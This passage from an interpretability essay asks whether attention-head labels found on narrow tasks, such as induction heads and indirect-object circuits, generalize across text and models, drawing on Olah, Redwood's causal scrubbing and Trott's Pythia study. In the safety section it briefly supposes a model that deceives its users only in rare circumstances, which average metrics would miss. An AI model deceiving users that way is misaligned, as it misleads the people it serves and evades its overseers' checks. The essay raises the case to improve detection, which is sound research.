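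The difference affects what the researcher can predict. The corrected name "floppy ear detector" lets the researcher predict how the neuron will respond to breeds that nobody has tested. If a unit has several unrelated functions, learning one of them doesn't help predict the others. If an attention head's name is too narrow, the score on the narrow dataset reflects the right function, but p is too small because the function applies in more contexts than the researcher counted. If the head is polysemantic, p may be correct, and the rest of the head's importance comes from its other functions.

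Olah drew this distinction in a dispute about induction heads. A participant had argued that research on induction heads also studies a component on a particular kind of text, since these heads do an unspecified amount of other work. The participant conceded that induction occurs in far more text than the indirect-object task does. Olah moderately disagreed, saying that most induction heads are "at least primarily induction heads". He considered previous-token heads an even clearer case, especially in larger models.

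His evidence came from looking at what these heads do on many random passages, which he said he had not done very rigorously. He also thought induction heads might be slightly polysemantic, with one strong main function, and said that such heads are hard to tell apart from truly monosemantic ones.

The post *some common confusion about induction heads* calls the standard mechanism the best short description of induction heads. If one could keep only a single path through the model for each of a head's inputs, the induction path would probably recover the most loss. But the heads use many more paths, whose functions are unclear, and the post leaves open whether the standard account is "mostly true but missing details" or covers only a small part of what the heads do.

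The post bases this on *causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, a Redwood study of a model with two attention layers of eight heads each and no MLPs. The researchers state a hypothesis by taking the full graph of the model's computation and deleting every connection that supposedly doesn't matter. They can then test whether the deleted connections do matter. A failed test shows that the description of the mechanism is incomplete, but not that the head has an unrelated function, because the extra connections could serve a more sophisticated form of induction, such as matching several tokens in a row.

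Olah made this objection, and the participant who had cited the results agreed that the results were probably about a different question. Olah said that he and his colleagues had always expected induction heads to match longer sequences too. He also admitted that they had misunderstood the particular induction heads in their paper's two-layer model because of a bug in a software library he had written. So the researchers got details of the mechanism wrong in one of the best-known examples, although the label still applied.

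Adam Scherlis's replication addresses the question more directly. In it, simple matching rules recovered about 75% of the loss difference caused by ablating an induction head. This favors "mostly true", but the replication tested only one head, and the remaining quarter could be looser matching or a separate function.

Olah argues that "mostly monosemantic" is often good enough, because a head's other functions, if weak, will interfere only slightly when a researcher traces a circuit through the head. But how weak they are depends on the text. A function that accounts for 5% of a head's effect on web pages may account for nearly all of it on a prompt where the main function is inactive. A researcher trying to explain one strange output may be studying such a prompt.

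### Narrow tasks as model organisms

Wang and colleagues defended work on narrow cases by comparing them to model organisms. Biologists study fruit flies because they are convenient, and many methods and ideas developed on them apply elsewhere. A templated task offers similar advantages. It has a known right answer, sentences that line up token by token, and a circuit that other researchers can use to check new methods.

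The indirect-object task has been productive in this way. The team found backup name movers and negative name movers there, and later researchers found self-repair and copy suppression on ordinary text. In both cases the narrow task revealed a phenomenon, and broad data showed how general it was. This supports using narrow tasks to develop methods and hypotheses, but not naming a head's general function after one task, just as biologists don't assume that a drug that works in mice will work in people.

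The Redwood researcher who considered the task marginal questioned whether a large model is needed, since one could train a small model on indirect-object sentences alone and study that instead. Olah said he might prefer this, depending on how researchers did the analysis and what they wanted to learn. A small model trained on one task has plenty of spare capacity, so its functions may not need to share components. Researchers can also test it on everything it was trained to do, so no untested part of the training data can contradict the explanation. It is uncertain how well the small model represents a large one, but this limitation is at least obvious.

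Adhikari's two-head model, trained only on a symbolic version of the task, shows how serious the limitation can be. The explanation of that model is probably correct, but researchers would have learned little from it about the name movers, S-inhibition heads or backup heads in GPT-2 small.

Narrow cases are also worth studying in a real model. As the Redwood researcher pointed out, people will want to know why a model behaved strangely in a particular situation. We can't explain that by studying a toy model, and the explanation will probably have to refer to what the same components do on broader data, since training on that data shaped them.

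### What web text leaves out

Broad data, in turn, makes it hard to detect a head that matters only in rare contexts. By the mixture formula, the head that is worth 2 nats in one context out of 100,000 contributes only 0.00002 nats to the average. Suppose that the effect of removing it varies from token to token with a standard deviation of 0.1 nats. The standard error of the average over n tokens is then 0.1/√n. To detect the head's contribution, the standard error should be no more than half that size, or 0.00001 nats, which takes at least 100 million tokens. Even then, the average would not show which contexts were responsible.

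A low average on web text doesn't rule out a large effect on a rare task either. KL divergence is never negative, so effects in different contexts can't cancel, and the formula gives an upper limit:

I_task ≤ I_web / p

If the average divergence is 0.01 nats and p is 1 in 100,000, the limit is 1,000 nats, which is too high to rule anything out. A researcher who discarded every head with a low score on web text could therefore discard the only heads that matter for some rare behavior.

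Rare behaviors may be the most important ones for safety. Olah notes that in many pessimistic scenarios for AI, simple safety techniques appear to work and then fail in subtle or abrupt ways. A model that deceived its users only in exceptional circumstances would do so on very few tokens. The loss also doesn't measure consequences. A given drop in the log probability of the right word raises the loss by the same number of nats in a recipe as in instructions for a medicine.

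Chat models and agents mainly process instructions, conversations, program code and tool output rather than web text. Suppose that one function of a head is worth 2 nats in contexts that make up 1 in 100,000 tokens of web text but 1 in 100 tokens of an agent's input. Its average contribution rises from 0.00002 nats on web text to 0.02 nats on the agent's input, twice that of a function worth 0.01 nats everywhere, so the head's main role changes even though its weights stay the same. A head's main role therefore always depends on the body of text used to measure it. The training data is the natural choice for explaining why a head formed, while the text a model processes in use is a better choice for predicting what the head will do there.

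Even a dataset of ordinary sentences can mislead. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked at the sentences that most strongly activated individual neurons in BERT, a Google language model that fills in missing words. Within one dataset, a neuron's top sentences often shared an obvious pattern, which suggested that the neuron represented a simple concept. In another dataset, the same neuron's top sentences could share a completely different pattern. The researchers attributed this partly to the datasets, each of which covers only a narrow range of possible English sentences, and recommended testing any such explanation on more than one dataset.

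Their study examined neuron activations rather than ablations of attention heads, but the problem is similar. OpenWebText is much broader than fifteen templates, but it is still one selection of web pages, and a researcher who reads only the passages with the strongest attention sees a small part of it.

It would help to report a head's importance separately for each kind of context, along with how common each kind is:

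I_D = p_1 · I_1 + p_2 · I_2 + … + p_k · I_k

Researchers could then sample rare contexts more heavily to measure them well, and afterward weight each kind of context by its actual share of the text. For a different use of the model, they could substitute different shares, much as Olah suggests combining a table of binding affinities with a list of the proteins present. This works only if the head behaves similarly within each kind of context wherever it occurs. The failures of transfer between variants of the same task show that seemingly small differences in wording can matter.

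### Grounds for extending a finding

A related problem is whether a finding about one model applies to another. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, argues that the field lacks principles for deciding this. He defines a model instance by its architecture, its parameters and its training data, and proposes five ways in which parts of two instances might correspond. He tested two of them on previous-token heads:

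| Type of correspondence | What the two models share | Result for previous-token heads |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | Heads that do the same thing | Not tested beyond attention patterns |
| Developmental | Heads that form at a similar point in training | Strong agreement |
| Positional | Heads in the same layer or at a similar relative depth | Limited agreement |
| Relational | Heads that interact with other parts in the same way | Not tested |
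| Configurational | Heads that occupy similar regions in the space of weights | Not tested |

Trott considers function the minimum standard. The other types can strengthen the case that two heads are the same kind of thing, but they are not required.

For the test, he used Pythia models of four sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with nine versions of each that differed in their random starting point. He ran them on ten English stories of about 1,000 words each and calculated how much attention each head gave to the preceding token:

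R_h = (1/(n − 1)) · Σ A_h(i, i − 1), for i from 2 to n

Here n is the number of tokens in a sentence and A_h is the head's attention weight. In all four model sizes, heads with a high score appeared after roughly 1,000 training steps, or about two billion tokens. Trott compared how each model's highest score changed over training and found an average correlation of 0.99 between versions of the same size and 0.95 between different sizes. Larger models developed the heads slightly earlier and reached higher scores. The layer in which the heads formed was much less predictable. In the smallest model, it was usually layer 3 in some versions and layer 4 in others.

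A researcher who finds a previous-token head in one Pythia model therefore has good reason to expect one in another, but not to expect it at the same layer and head index. The evidence covers only closely related models trained on the same data, and only where the heads attend. Trott acknowledges that he did not investigate how they affect predictions.

His framework is about different models, and he mentions prompts only in a footnote, as a further source of variation that would complicate matters. The heads' attention was very consistent across the ten stories, which is some evidence of stability across texts, though all ten were English stories.

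Trott also suggests which mechanisms are most likely to generalize, using induction heads as his example. Their function is defined in terms of tokens, the units the model processes, rather than a category that people brought to the analysis. This function clearly helps predict the next token. It can also extend to more abstract matches, which could make it useful for explaining higher-level behavior.

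The same criteria seem reasonable for deciding whether a finding will extend from a narrow dataset to other text. A function that helps to predict the next token in many kinds of writing, such as attending to the previous token, will have a large p, so its importance on a narrow dataset is more likely to reflect something the head does often. Choosing between two names in a sentence about a gift is useful in fewer kinds of writing, so a researcher who finds a head that matters there has more reason to look for a broader function before naming the head.
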